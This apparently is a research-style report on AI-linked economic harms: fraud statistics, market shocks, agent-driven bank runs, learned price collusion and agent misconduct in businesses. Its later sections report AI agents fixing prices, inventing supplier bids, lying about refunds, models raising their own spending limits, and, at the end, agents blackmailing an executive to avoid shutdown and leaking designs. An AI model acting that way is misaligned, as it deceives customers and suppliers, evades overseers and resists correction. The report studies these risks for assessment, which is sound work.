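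The FBI received 89,129 extortion complaints in 2025, with losses of $122 million. Only 1,764 of them mentioned AI, with losses of $2.9 million. More than 75,000 submissions concerned sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual images. People under 20 made 11,316 of these submissions and lost about $115 each on average. The financial losses badly understate the harm, since money is not the main injury to a frightened teenager. Image generators worsen the threat because criminals no longer need a real picture.

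### Recorded losses and forecasts

The FBI recorded $20.9 billion in internet-crime losses in 2025, from just over a million complaints. It labelled 22,364 of those complaints as AI-related, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of all losses. Under California's single-incident test, the losses from these thousands of separate cases would not simply be added together. Investment fraud caused by far the largest share of the AI-labelled losses, followed by business email compromise, where a fraudster imitates or takes over a business email account to redirect a payment.

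| Crime type | All reported losses, 2025 | AI-labelled losses | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
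| Extortion | $122 million | $3 million | 2.4% |
| All types | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

The shares are approximate, partly because the FBI's full list of AI-labelled losses by crime type adds up to about $95 million less than its headline figure. More importantly, the label depends on what victims report. PPC Land's *ai linked fraud costs americans 893 million fbi reports for 2025* describes the labelled cases as schemes "referencing AI", and the FBI says many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. A victim is unlikely to notice a good voice clone, for example. The label may also cover cases that involved no AI, such as a complaint about a fake "AI trading" platform that didn't use any.

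Estimates that try to correct for unreported crime are much higher. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, put the 2025 cost of online scams and crimes at $148.2 billion and that of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are about seven times the FBI's. The AI estimate therefore looks like the FBI's AI figure multiplied by the same factor as the total, in which case it gives no independent information about how much fraud involves AI.

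Consultancies' forecasts need even more care. In 2024 Deloitte predicted that generative AI could help push US fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. Steady growth between those figures would give about $22 billion in 2025, close to the FBI's total for that year. But the FBI's total includes fraud of every kind, so the match doesn't show that generative AI contributed to the growth. For the same reason, it is a mistake to quote the $40 billion as a measure of AI fraud, for which the recorded figure is $893 million.

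### Has AI raised total losses?

Criminals clearly use AI, but they might be using it to steal money they would have stolen anyway. Reported losses rose by about $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025. Even if none of the losses labelled as AI-related would have happened without AI, they would account for only about a fifth of the increase. The FBI did not use this label in earlier years, so its data can't show a trend.

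Business email compromise is a better test, because convincing imitation should help there more than almost anywhere. According to the FBI, losses rose from $2.95 billion in 2023 to $3.05 billion in 2025, an increase of about 3%, which is less than inflation. Phishing and spoofing complaints fell over the same period from about 299,000 to 192,000, although some people may have stopped noticing or reporting them. These figures fit AI replacing older methods of fraud better than they fit a surge in fraud.

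By contrast, investment fraud losses grew from $4.57 billion to $8.65 billion in those two years, and these scams rely on long conversations, where AI can save the most labour. The interviews by Gressel and colleagues also suggest that AI is involved in far more of them than the 7.3% in the table. But some of these scams may have succeeded without AI, since a worker who translates messages with ChatGPT could have reached the same victim with older translation software. Cryptocurrency and the spread of scam compounds could also explain much of the growth. OpenAI's October 2025 report on malicious use of its models found criminals adding AI to existing methods to work faster.

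AI has probably added to investment-fraud losses, but nobody has shown by how much, or that it has raised total losses. One test would be to compare losses across countries with different languages. If AI translation brings in new victims, losses should have risen most where few fraudsters spoke the local language before 2023.

### Stopping a fraud, and the cost to honest users

Romance-baiting is hard to recognise, which makes it difficult for AI developers to block. When Gressel and colleagues ran 250 synthetic romance-baiting dialogues through three commercial filters, none of the filters correctly detected any of them. One of the filters, Meta's Llama Guard 3, caught 97.6% of tax scams, which contain obvious threats. A filter strict enough to stop friendly messages from a stranger would also interfere with many ordinary friendships.

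A call-back to a known number comes later on the path, just before the payment. Suppose each call costs about $7 in staff time. The average business email compromise complaint to the FBI involved a loss of about $123,000, so a check that always worked would pay for itself if more than about one in 17,500 checked requests were fraudulent. Honest suppliers get paid a little later, and an urgent payment may have to wait until a director answers the phone. The check is useless against an extortionist with a real secret, because the victim already knows who is asking and why.

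Delaying a payment gives the victim time to reconsider. Since October 2024, UK rules have let banks hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. But fraud is rare, so screening can delay far more honest payments than fraudulent ones. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, and a bank's screening catches 80% of frauds but also stops 1% of honest payments. Out of a million payments, it would delay 80 frauds and almost 10,000 honest payments, or about 125 honest payments for every fraud. Most of the honest customers would only be annoyed, but someone buying a house could miss the completion date. Banks can delay fewer honest payments by concentrating on large payments to new recipients.

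A quick freeze can still save some of the money after a fraudulent payment has gone through. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team took on 3,900 cases and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved, or 58%. That rate would not apply to fraud in general, since the team can act only when it hears in time. The frozen sum equals about 3% of all losses reported that year. Cryptocurrency, which featured in 74% of the AI-labelled losses, is usually harder to recall than a bank transfer. Freezes do not affect most honest users, but they can lock up the money of an account holder who did not know the payment was stolen.

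Making banks liable for fraud gives them a reason to prevent it. In the United States, federal rules protect consumers mainly against transfers they did not authorise, which leaves out most people whom a fraudster persuades to pay. Since October 2024, British banks have generally had to reimburse people tricked into making a domestic transfer, initially up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. The receiving bank's share matters most for AI-assisted fraud, because it gives banks a reason to close the accounts through which stolen money moves, and AI does little to help fraudsters replace those accounts. Honest customers may face higher fees, more intrusive questions and accounts closed by mistake, and some may take less care once they expect a refund. The scheme would not have helped Arup, since it covers only individuals, very small businesses and small charities.

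## Market shocks and bank runs

A false report or a group of similar AI agents could cause losses across a whole market or bring down a bank, whereas most frauds take money from one victim at a time. A bank run happens when many depositors withdraw their money at once because they fear the bank will fail. Their withdrawals can make the bank fail even if its assets are worth more than its debts, because it has lent out most of its deposits and can't get the money back quickly.

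The best-documented market shocks and bank runs happened without AI agents, so an assessor has to work out what agents would add to existing dangers.

### False reports that move prices

A false report in a source that traders trust can move prices before anyone has checked it. Programs that scan the news place sell orders within a fraction of a second. Firms that normally stand ready to buy withdraw their offers until they know what has happened, so even modest selling pushes the price down sharply. The drop triggers other investors' standing orders to sell below a certain price. Buyers return once the report is corrected, but anyone who sold near the bottom has lost money.

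In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell by about 0.9% within minutes, a paper loss of roughly $136 billion. The index recovered almost as quickly after the agency and the White House denied the report.

A fake, apparently AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon had a much smaller effect when it spread in May 2023. One of the accounts that shared it posed as a Bloomberg news feed. The S&P 500 dipped by no more than about 0.3% and recovered within minutes.

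The hackers in 2013 controlled the agency's real account, which an image generator can't provide, so the credibility of the source may matter more than the quality of the fake. But two cases are weak evidence for this, especially since both are famous because prices moved, and fakes that traders ignored left little record.

A false report can move markets without forged evidence if investors badly want to believe it. In April 2025, US shares jumped by several percent on a false report that the government was considering a 90-day pause in new tariffs, then lost much of that gain when the White House denied it.

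Paper losses greatly overstate the harm from a brief shock. In August 2000, a former employee of a press-release service issued a fake announcement about Emulex, a maker of networking equipment. The shares fell by about 60% in roughly 15 minutes, cutting the company's market value by $2.2 billion. US authorities put investors' actual losses at nearly $110 million, or 5% of the fall in market value. Shareholders who didn't sell recovered their losses, and those who bought at the bottom gained at the sellers' expense. An assessor should therefore estimate how many shares changed hands at the wrong price.

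Causing a shock is also easier than profiting from it. The Emulex culprit made about $240,000. US authorities accused a Scottish trader of posting false tweets in 2013 about two small companies. One company's share price fell 28% before the exchange halted trading. Shareholders lost more than $1.6 million, while the trader made about $97. The difficulty of profiting should deter some criminals, but not a hostile state that only wants disruption.

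AI makes it easier to fabricate photographs, articles and eyewitness posts that seem to confirm a false report. It can also help trading firms check a claim against other sources, so its net effect on this kind of shock is unclear.

### AI agents that sell together

Even a true report could cause a crash if many trading agents use the same few models. The agents read the news, reach the same conclusion and sell. The price falls, and the agents may treat the fall as more bad news and sell again.

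Suppose 100 funds each hold $1 billion of a bond, and each has a 10% chance of selling it in response to some announcement. On average they sell $10 billion whether or not their decisions are linked. The usual spread around that average, the standard deviation, depends heavily on the correlation $\rho$ between any two funds' decisions:

$$\sigma = q\sqrt{Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]}$$

Here $N$ is the number of funds, $p$ the chance that each sells and $q$ the amount each holds. If the funds decide independently, $\rho$ is 0 and the standard deviation is $3 billion, so sales of $30 billion are almost impossible. A correlation of only 0.2 raises the standard deviation to about $14 billion. If all the funds follow one model exactly, there is a 90% chance that nobody sells and a 10% chance that everyone sells, which puts $100 billion of bonds on the market at once. Years of calm trading would therefore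 be poor evidence that such a market is safe.

Borrowing makes the fall worse by forcing funds to sell. A fund that buys $10 billion of bonds with $1 billion of its own money and $9 billion of borrowed money loses half of its own money if prices drop by 5%. To restore its original ratio of assets to its own money, it has to sell $4.5 billion of bonds, regardless of its AI model's output.

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, discussed the risk on 16 November 2026 in *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), he said that traders using a few models trained on overlapping data could respond to new information in similar ways, and that a shared flaw or manipulated inputs could then disrupt markets more broadly. An attacker could exploit this with a false report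 written to mislead the models, even if it would not fool an experienced trader.

Experiments have so far given mixed results. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), by Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, describes an experiment in which language models played a trading game previously tested on finance professionals. Each trader gets a private hint about an asset's value, sees what earlier traders did, and then decides whether to trade. The models relied more on their own hints than the professionals had, and followed the crowd less. But they could be led to herd when following the crowd was the rational choice and their instructions explicitly told them to maximise profit.

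This is reassuring about panic, but it doesn't address Barr's concern. Traders in the game start with separate hints, whereas agents built on one model may read the same news, draw the same conclusion and sell together without copying anyone.

*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), by Thomas Henning, Colin Camerer and colleagues, put language models into a simulated market in which human players tend to produce a price bubble. The models kept prices closer to the asset's real value, but their strategies varied less than people's. Such trading is good for everyday pricing but could do harm if the shared strategy is wrong.

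Instructions can restore some of the variety. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira gave simulated traders different roles, such as buying undervalued shares or following price trends. The traders kept to their roles even when doing so lost them money. Two funds could therefore use the same model and still take opposite sides of a trade, although Lopez-Lira warned that similar prompts could produce similar trades. All three studies used simulated markets, so they can't show how similarly competing firms' agents would trade in real markets.

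Investors already crowd into the same trades without AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes hedge funds that use borrowed money to pursue similar strategies in several countries' government bonds. Market intelligence suggested that their selling had contributed to a rise in French bond yields (a fall in bond prices), though the effect on other markets was limited. To show that AI increases this crowding, an assessor would need to compare how similarly firms trade with and without a shared model, after the same news and with similar strategies.

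### How fast a bank can run out of money

In an agent-driven run, customers give AI agents access to their accounts and a broad instruction, such as to keep their savings safe and earn the best rate. The agents watch interest rates and news about the bank. When a warning sign appears, many of them order transfers at about the same time. The bank pays from its liquid assets, meaning cash and whatever it can sell almost immediately. Once these run out, it has to borrow, sell loans at a loss or stop paying.

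Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) reports Barr as saying that until now a customer has had to order each transfer. He said that if many customers used similar AI agents, bank runs could unfold in minutes, faster than banks manage their cash or regulators can step in.

The time a bank has is its liquid assets $L$ divided by the hourly outflow $r$:

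$$T = \frac{L}{r}$$

A bank with $20 billion in liquid assets lasts ten hours if depositors withdraw $2 billion an hour, and two hours if they withdraw $10 billion an hour. The 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies, shows how fast people can already withdraw money. Its customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March, about $4.2 billion an hour over ten hours. By the next morning, when regulators closed the bank, they had asked for another $100 billion. In 2008, customers of Washington Mutual, a larger bank, took about ten days to withdraw $17 billion.

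Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had about $173 billion in deposits at the end of 2022. The table scales SVB's outflows down to a hypothetical bank with $100 billion in deposits and $20 billion in liquid assets. It also spreads the second day's requests over ten hours.

| Case | Outflow per hour | Time until liquid assets run out |
|---|---|---|
| Slow run | $2 billion | 10 hours |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 9 March, scaled | $2.4 billion | About 8 hours |
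| Silicon Valley Bank, requests for 10 March, scaled | $5.8 billion | About 3.5 hours |
| Fast run | $10 billion | 2 hours |
| Run "in minutes" | $60 billion | 20 minutes |

The fast run is less than twice as fast as the withdrawals that Silicon Valley Bank's customers were preparing for the second day of its run. BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten?* notes that smartphone banking and social media had already sped up that run, and argues that agents would also remove people's reaction time. But Silicon Valley Bank was unusual. More than 90% of its deposits were above the US deposit insurance limit of $250,000 per customer at each bank. Many customers also took advice from the same few venture capital investors, who told them to withdraw their money. That shared advice may have had much the same effect as a shared AI model would.

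Agents acting alone could exhaust the hypothetical bank's $20 billion in liquid assets only if they controlled at least 20% of its deposits. If they controlled 5% and moved everything at once, the bank would lose $5 billion, and the remaining $15 billion would last 7.5 hours at the slow rate instead of ten. Agents with a smaller share could still start a run if other depositors heard about the sudden outflow and decided to follow.

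The risk also depends on whose money the agents control. A household with $8,000 in an insured account has little reason to flee a failing bank, and neither does an agent that understands deposit insurance. A company with $30 million in one account has a strong reason to leave, because most of that money is uninsured. An assessor should therefore pay more attention to software that manages company cash than to household assistants, even if household assistants are far more numerous.

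AI agents could drain a healthy bank by moving customers' savings to accounts with better rates. If the bank pays 0.5% on savings and a competitor pays 4%, a customer with $10,000 loses $350 a year by staying. Many people never get round to moving, but an agent would. The bank could match the competitor, but paying an extra 3.5 percentage points on all $100 billion of its deposits would cost it $3.5 billion a year. Savers would benefit from that competition, so an assessor shouldn't count the lost profit as harm in itself, but should count the damage if the bank failed or had to cut lending sharply.

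*AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) reports that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make it unlikely that an agent will soon sweep consumers' deposits out of their banks. Inertia protects banks less than it appears to, because customers who would never compare rates themselves might still install an assistant that does, and they would have to give it permission to move money only once.

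### Rumours and withdrawals

A rumour could start a run among people or AI agents. The best-known study of AI-written rumours about banks comes from Say No to Disinfo, a British campaign group, and Fenimore Harper, a communications firm. In early 2025 they used AI to create false stories and social media posts suggesting that customers' money was unsafe, and showed these to 500 UK bank customers. About a third said they were extremely likely to move their money as a result, and another 27% said somewhat likely.

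The researchers combined these answers with average deposits, advertising prices and estimates of how many people would see the posts. They concluded that £10 of social media advertising could move up to £1 million in deposits. If each customer who left had £10,000 in the bank, that would be one withdrawal for every 10p spent.

The estimate treats stated intentions as behaviour. Survey respondents don't have to open another account or redirect their salary, and no bank tries to reassure them. If only one in 50 of those who said they would move their money actually did so, the £1 million would fall to £20,000. That would still be a lot for £10 of advertising, so the study justifies running a better test, but its figure shouldn't be used as a loss estimate.

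Past bank runs show that rumours can prompt customers to withdraw money, though only alongside other causes. In June 2014, customers of Bulgaria's First Investment Bank withdrew about 800 million leva (roughly €400 million) in a day after false warnings spread by email and text message. The central bank had taken control of another large Bulgarian bank a week earlier, so people had reason to worry. Government support kept First Investment Bank open. In 2019, a false rumour on WhatsApp brought customers of Britain's Metro Bank to its branches to collect their valuables, a few months after the bank had admitted a serious accounting error.

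People could write those messages without AI. AI's main contribution would probably be to produce many versions in several languages and to keep answering worried customers after the bank issued a denial. An assessor should first ask whether the bank has a real weakness that would make a rumour believable, because both of these banks were vulnerable before the messages appeared.

### How near the danger is

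In autumn 2026, the authorities warned mostly about what agents could do as they spread. Barr said that, as far as he knew, nobody was yet using generative AI at scale to trade autonomously. But he said large banks were finding agents that tried to act in customers' accounts, and the banks couldn't confirm that the customers had agreed. He didn't name the banks or say how many incidents there had been. An assistant using a password its owner had shared might look the same to a bank as a thief's agent.

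Pape (2026) reported a similar problem in June in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Two industry leaders said banks had not designed their fraud and identity controls for software that acts as the customer. This matters in a run because a bank that can't recognise agents can't measure how much of its deposits they control.

According to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*, 87% of the contacts surveyed for the Federal Reserve's November stability report named AI as a salient risk. Their worries included cyberattacks, complicated borrowing by AI companies and a drop in share prices if AI earnings disappoint, so the 87% is not an estimate of the danger from agent-driven runs or herding.

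The Bank of England also emphasized other risks, concluding that more sophisticated agents and openly available models were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. It added that common technologies and providers were making financial firms more connected. If many banks rely on one AI supplier, an outage there could stop payments at all of them, even if nobody sold assets or withdrew money. In 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, had already listed dependence on a few suppliers and correlated trading among the main vulnerabilities AI creates in the financial system. In a follow-up report in October 2025, it found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring them.

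In a survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of the firms that answered the full survey had deployed AI agents, but only about 2% reported giving them broad autonomy. The 80% includes firms whose agents can draft a report for a trader but can't sell a bond by themselves. In the same authorities' 2024 survey, firms described about 2% of their AI uses as fully autonomous. Because that figure counts uses rather than firms, comparing the two surveys can't establish a trend, but neither suggests that British firms have handed over control on a large scale.

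These results suggest that firms' own agents are unlikely to cause a crash soon. They are weaker evidence of how large a crash could be, because a survey that counts firms gives a small broker the same weight as a fund with £100 billion. Firms that are keen on AI may also have been more willing to complete the full survey, in which case 80% would be too high for the whole industry.

The survey is of very little use for assessing deposit runs, because the agents involved would belong to customers. A bank with no autonomous agents of its own could still lose its deposits if customers' agents withdrew them. An assessor would need to know the share of deposits that outside agents can reach and the share they can move without further approval. Banks would have to collect both figures from their own records. A small number of company accounts could matter more than millions of household accounts.

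FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* describes a Senate hearing in which Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked what should happen if agents looking for risk suddenly cause a run. The nominee, Rebekah Jurata, promised to coordinate with other regulators but named no specific safeguards. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, argued that customers should not yet give agents access to their accounts, because an attacker could hide instructions that make an agent empty one. The danger is real, but banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out, because they profit from customers who leave their savings at low rates.

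### Circuit breakers, human approval and withdrawal limits

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading after a large price move. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 normally halts the whole market for 15 minutes. The false tweet in 2013 moved the index by less than 1%, too little to trigger a halt. Individual shares have separate, tighter limits, typically 5% for the largest companies, which are better suited to false reports about a single firm.

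Some evidence suggests that even a very short trading pause can work. In the flash crash of May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. An automatic five-second halt in a major futures contract gave buyers time to return, and the contract's price began to recover, although many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes. A pause helps most when traders can use it to find out that a report is false, and less if every agent would still sell when trading resumes.

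Badly designed trading halts can make selling worse, because traders hurry to get out before the market closes. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it closed the market early on two days. AI agents could calculate that a halt is near faster than people can, and sell sooner.

Requiring human approval slows an agent to the speed at which its owner responds. Suppose agents at the hypothetical bank propose $20 billion in transfers, but each customer has to confirm on a phone. If customers approve a quarter of the money within an hour, the bank loses $5 billion in that hour instead of $20 billion. Barr asked for explicit checks of consent to each specific action. Such checks would make agents much less convenient for ordinary payments, and customers in a panic may approve every request without reading it. Banks could limit the burden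 by asking for confirmation only when an agent moves a large part of a customer's balance.

The bank has to enforce these rules in its own systems, because a limit that the agent can change is useless in a run, even if it works in normal times. BTC-ECHO describes a test by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten AI models could raise their own spending limits on digital wallets without a person's approval. The wallets came from Circle, a company that issues digital dollars. Barr said some models had treated safeguards as obstacles to overcome.

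Withdrawal limits give a bank the most time but burden honest customers the most. If agents control $20 billion and may move only 10% of each balance per day without the customer's confirmation, they can withdraw at most $2 billion unconfirmed on the first day. A similar limit on all withdrawals could leave a healthy company unable to pay its staff. It could also itself start a run, since customers who expect a limit have a reason to withdraw before it applies. A limit on agents alone carries less of this risk because customers can still move their money themselves.

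Banks can also keep paying withdrawals for longer, without restricting customers, by arranging in advance to borrow against their loans and bonds. If the hypothetical bank could immediately borrow $30 billion from the central bank, it would have $50 billion to pay out and, at $10 billion an hour, would last five hours instead of two. Silicon Valley Bank had made few such preparations and could not move enough assets to the Federal Reserve in time to borrow what it needed. In a run that lasts minutes, a bank could borrow only through arrangements it had already made and tested.

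## Misconduct by AI agents working inside businesses

A single AI agent can cause losses just by using the ordinary authority that a business gives it. Suppose a retailer lets an agent set prices, write product descriptions, negotiate with suppliers, brief managers and sort the directors' email. The agent could overcharge customers, mislead them, lie to a supplier, skew a manager's decision or use a private email to threaten someone. Most of these acts would look like routine work in the firm's records. They are usually unsanctioned, meaning that neither the developer nor the firm asked for them.

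### How two sellers keep prices high without an agreement

In learned collusion, pricing programs learn to keep prices above the competitive level, although nobody told them to and they exchange no messages.

Suppose two shops sell similar kettles. If both charge a high price, each earns $1,000 a week, and if both charge a low price, each earns $600. If only one cuts its price, it takes most of the customers and earns $1,500, while the other earns $200. A shop that looked only one week ahead would always cut its price. But if the other shop responds with two weeks of low prices, the first shop gains $500 once and then earns $400 less in each of the next two weeks, so the cut costs it $300 overall. A pricing program that has learned this pattern will keep its price high.

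The threat works only on a seller that cares enough about future profit. Let $\delta$ be the value today of a dollar earned next week. If a price cut would lead to low prices forever, keeping the price high pays when

$$\delta \ge \frac{\pi_{\text{cut}} - \pi_{\text{high}}}{\pi_{\text{cut}} - \pi_{\text{low}}}$$

where the three $\pi$ terms are the weekly profits from undercutting, from shared high prices and from shared low prices. For the kettle shops this is 500/900, so each keeps its price high if it values next week's dollar at 56 cents or more today.

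### Experiments with pricing and trading programs

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple pricing programs can learn to collude by trial and error. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the long-run profit expected from each price in each situation and updates it after every round. They settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. After a price cut, prices stayed low for a time, then gradually returned to their earlier level.

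The punishment matters because high prices alone don't prove collusion. A badly designed program might charge too much because it never learned that a lower price would earn more. Its owner would have a reason to replace it, but would likely keep a program whose high prices are profitable.

The Q-learning programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, which made them too slow to be an obvious danger. At one price change a day, 300,000 rounds would take about 820 years. However, the programs began raising prices much earlier, and a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it to set real prices.

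Language models need no such training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents sell competing products for 300 rounds. The agents saw recent prices and their own sales and profits, and wrote plans for the next round. The researchers told them to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. In 42 runs, the agents typically reached prices above the competitive level.

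Small changes in the instructions made a large difference. Agents set higher prices when the instructions repeated the importance of profit than when they mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Under the profit-focused version, profits came close to a monopolist's. Fish and colleagues then reset some runs to an earlier round and replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent set substantially higher prices, which is better evidence that plans affect prices than a correlation would be. In an August 2026 revision, they found that the main result also held for GPT-5.2.

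Traders in financial markets can collude by trading less on their private information. Heavy trading on that information moves the price and reduces everyone's profit, so the traders earn more if they all hold back. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated such traders using Q-learning programs, which learned to hold back in two ways. An earlier draft describes the first as punishment, in which the other programs trade more aggressively if one program trades more and moves the price. The second is a shared flaw in learning that makes all the programs react too weakly to what they know. Other investors lose in both cases, because prices reflect less information and the market becomes harder to trade in.

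Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that there can be no collusion without agreement or intent. He has a point about the word "collusion", which matters in court but much less to an investor who gets a worse price. The two mechanisms still need different remedies, because the first punishes any trader who breaks the pattern, while under the second a single trader with a better program could profit by breaking it.

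### Whether learned collusion survives in real markets

The usual objection to these experiments is that the sellers are too similar, since real competitors have different software, data and goals. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied these conditions in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents built mainly on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
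|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model | 21% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

These differences are large enough to change an assessment. If customers would spend $500 million a year at competitive prices and bought the same quantities regardless, a 22% increase would cost them an extra $110 million a year and a 3% increase $15 million. But using different models doesn't always keep prices down. When the larger model competed with the smaller one, it set a high price and the smaller one followed. Groups of three sellers also raised prices more than pairs did, although they took longer to do so.

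Whether pricing agents keep prices high also depends on how a firm connects the model to its market. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies markets for identical products, where the cheapest seller gets every customer and most older learning programs end up pricing near cost. Agents that set a price each round after reading the full price history, including the rival's prices, could keep prices high. Agents that received summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing only periodically tended to drive prices down. When the researchers mixed the two kinds, one agent sometimes held a high price while the other undercut it, and both stayed above cost.

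The simulations provide evidence of a real danger of collusion in markets with two or three sellers, but little evidence of one in crowded markets. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) finds that Q-learning programs can still collude even when demand changes.

There is little evidence from actual shops. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and others, which found that pricing software raised margins only where all local competitors had adopted it. The researchers had to infer from pricing patterns which stations used the software. Delta Air Lines has said it uses generative AI to set some domestic fares, but that alone is not evidence of collusion.

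### Deceptive selling

An agent that competes for customers can also gain by misleading them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write better sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. Simulated customers chose between two pitches for the same product, and the training reinforced the winning pitch. A second method also trained the models to predict the customers' comments. Another model then compared the pitches with the original product descriptions.

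Misleading pitches became more common even though the models were instructed to be truthful. The share of Qwen's pitches that were misleading rose from 0.91% to 1.43% under the first method, and Llama's rose from 2.28% to 2.60% under the second. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description never mentioned silicone.

The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% increase in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods, so the trade-off is less neat than it looks. The method that gave Llama its 6.3-point gain raised its misrepresentation by only 5.7%, while Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57% under a method that barely improved its sales. The counts are also small. If each model wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, Qwen's increase is about five pitches and Llama's is about three.

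El and Zou found similar patterns when they trained models to win votes and to win attention on social media. The effect was larger in one case, where the share of Qwen's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, so training a model to compete doesn't always make it less truthful.

The mechanism is still believable, because the training rewarded whatever persuaded customers, whether or not it was true. People preferred the trained Llama's pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, which shows that the persuasion works on humans, but not that false claims caused it. In a marketplace with a million listings, even Llama's increase of 0.32 percentage points would mean 3,200 more misleading descriptions, most of them too minor to be investigated.

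### Simulated shops and real ones

Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs, gives an agent a simulated vending machine business to run for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent manages stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom are dishonest. In the Arena version, several agents compete at one location and can email each other.

The email lets agents fix prices openly. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a July round in which all the agents bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and once the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. This is a conventional cartel agreement, which leaves a written record, unlike learned collusion.

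Claude Opus 5 made up supplier bids, broke truces and ignored refunds in the simulation, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Sol still finished ahead of it in the July round, with final balances of about $7,400 for Sol and $7,000 for Opus 5, according to TechFeed.

Misconduct varies between models from the same developer. Claude Opus 4.6 organised price coordination that raised the price of bottled water to $3, as Futurism reported in February 2026. Three months later, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* described a model that still fixed prices, but less often, and no longer lied about refunds. But Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, from June, reported that the newer Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. It also told a supplier about a cheaper competing quote that did not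 exist. A firm that upgrades its agent therefore can't assume that the new model will behave like the old one.

These simulations make misconduct unusually attractive because the agent is scored only on its final bank balance and faces no lawsuit or lasting loss of reputation. An agent whose records show signs that it recognised the simulation may also have behaved differently than it would in a real business. Still, a manager who tells an agent to maximise profit and checks only the monthly total creates a similar incentive. According to TechFeed, Anthropic had described Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models. That description and the simulation results could both be right, because an average over many kinds of task doesn't measure conduct under pressure to make money.

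Real shops run by agents have had more mundane problems so far. In Anthropic's Project Vend in 2025, a Claude agent ran a small shop in the company's office and lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to almost anyone who asked. This harmed the owner rather than the customers. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real vending machines with more than 500 users and just over $14,000 in total sales. That is too few sales to rule out rare misconduct, and the models were weaker than those in the 2026 simulations.

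### The blackmail tests

An agent that reads confidential messages can find secrets and threaten to reveal them. In June 2025, Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several developers for agentic misalignment, its term for a model deliberately taking a harmful action nobody requested. In the best-known test, an agent managed email at a fictional company. The messages revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the agent down that afternoon. The researchers counted how often the agent threatened to expose the affair. Such a threat would endanger both the executive's reputation and his control over the company's systems.

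In a simulated company described in "Agentic Misalignment", AI agents blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did this in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In another scenario, models leaked confidential designs to a competitor. Directly telling the models not to do these things reduced the misconduct but did not eliminate it.

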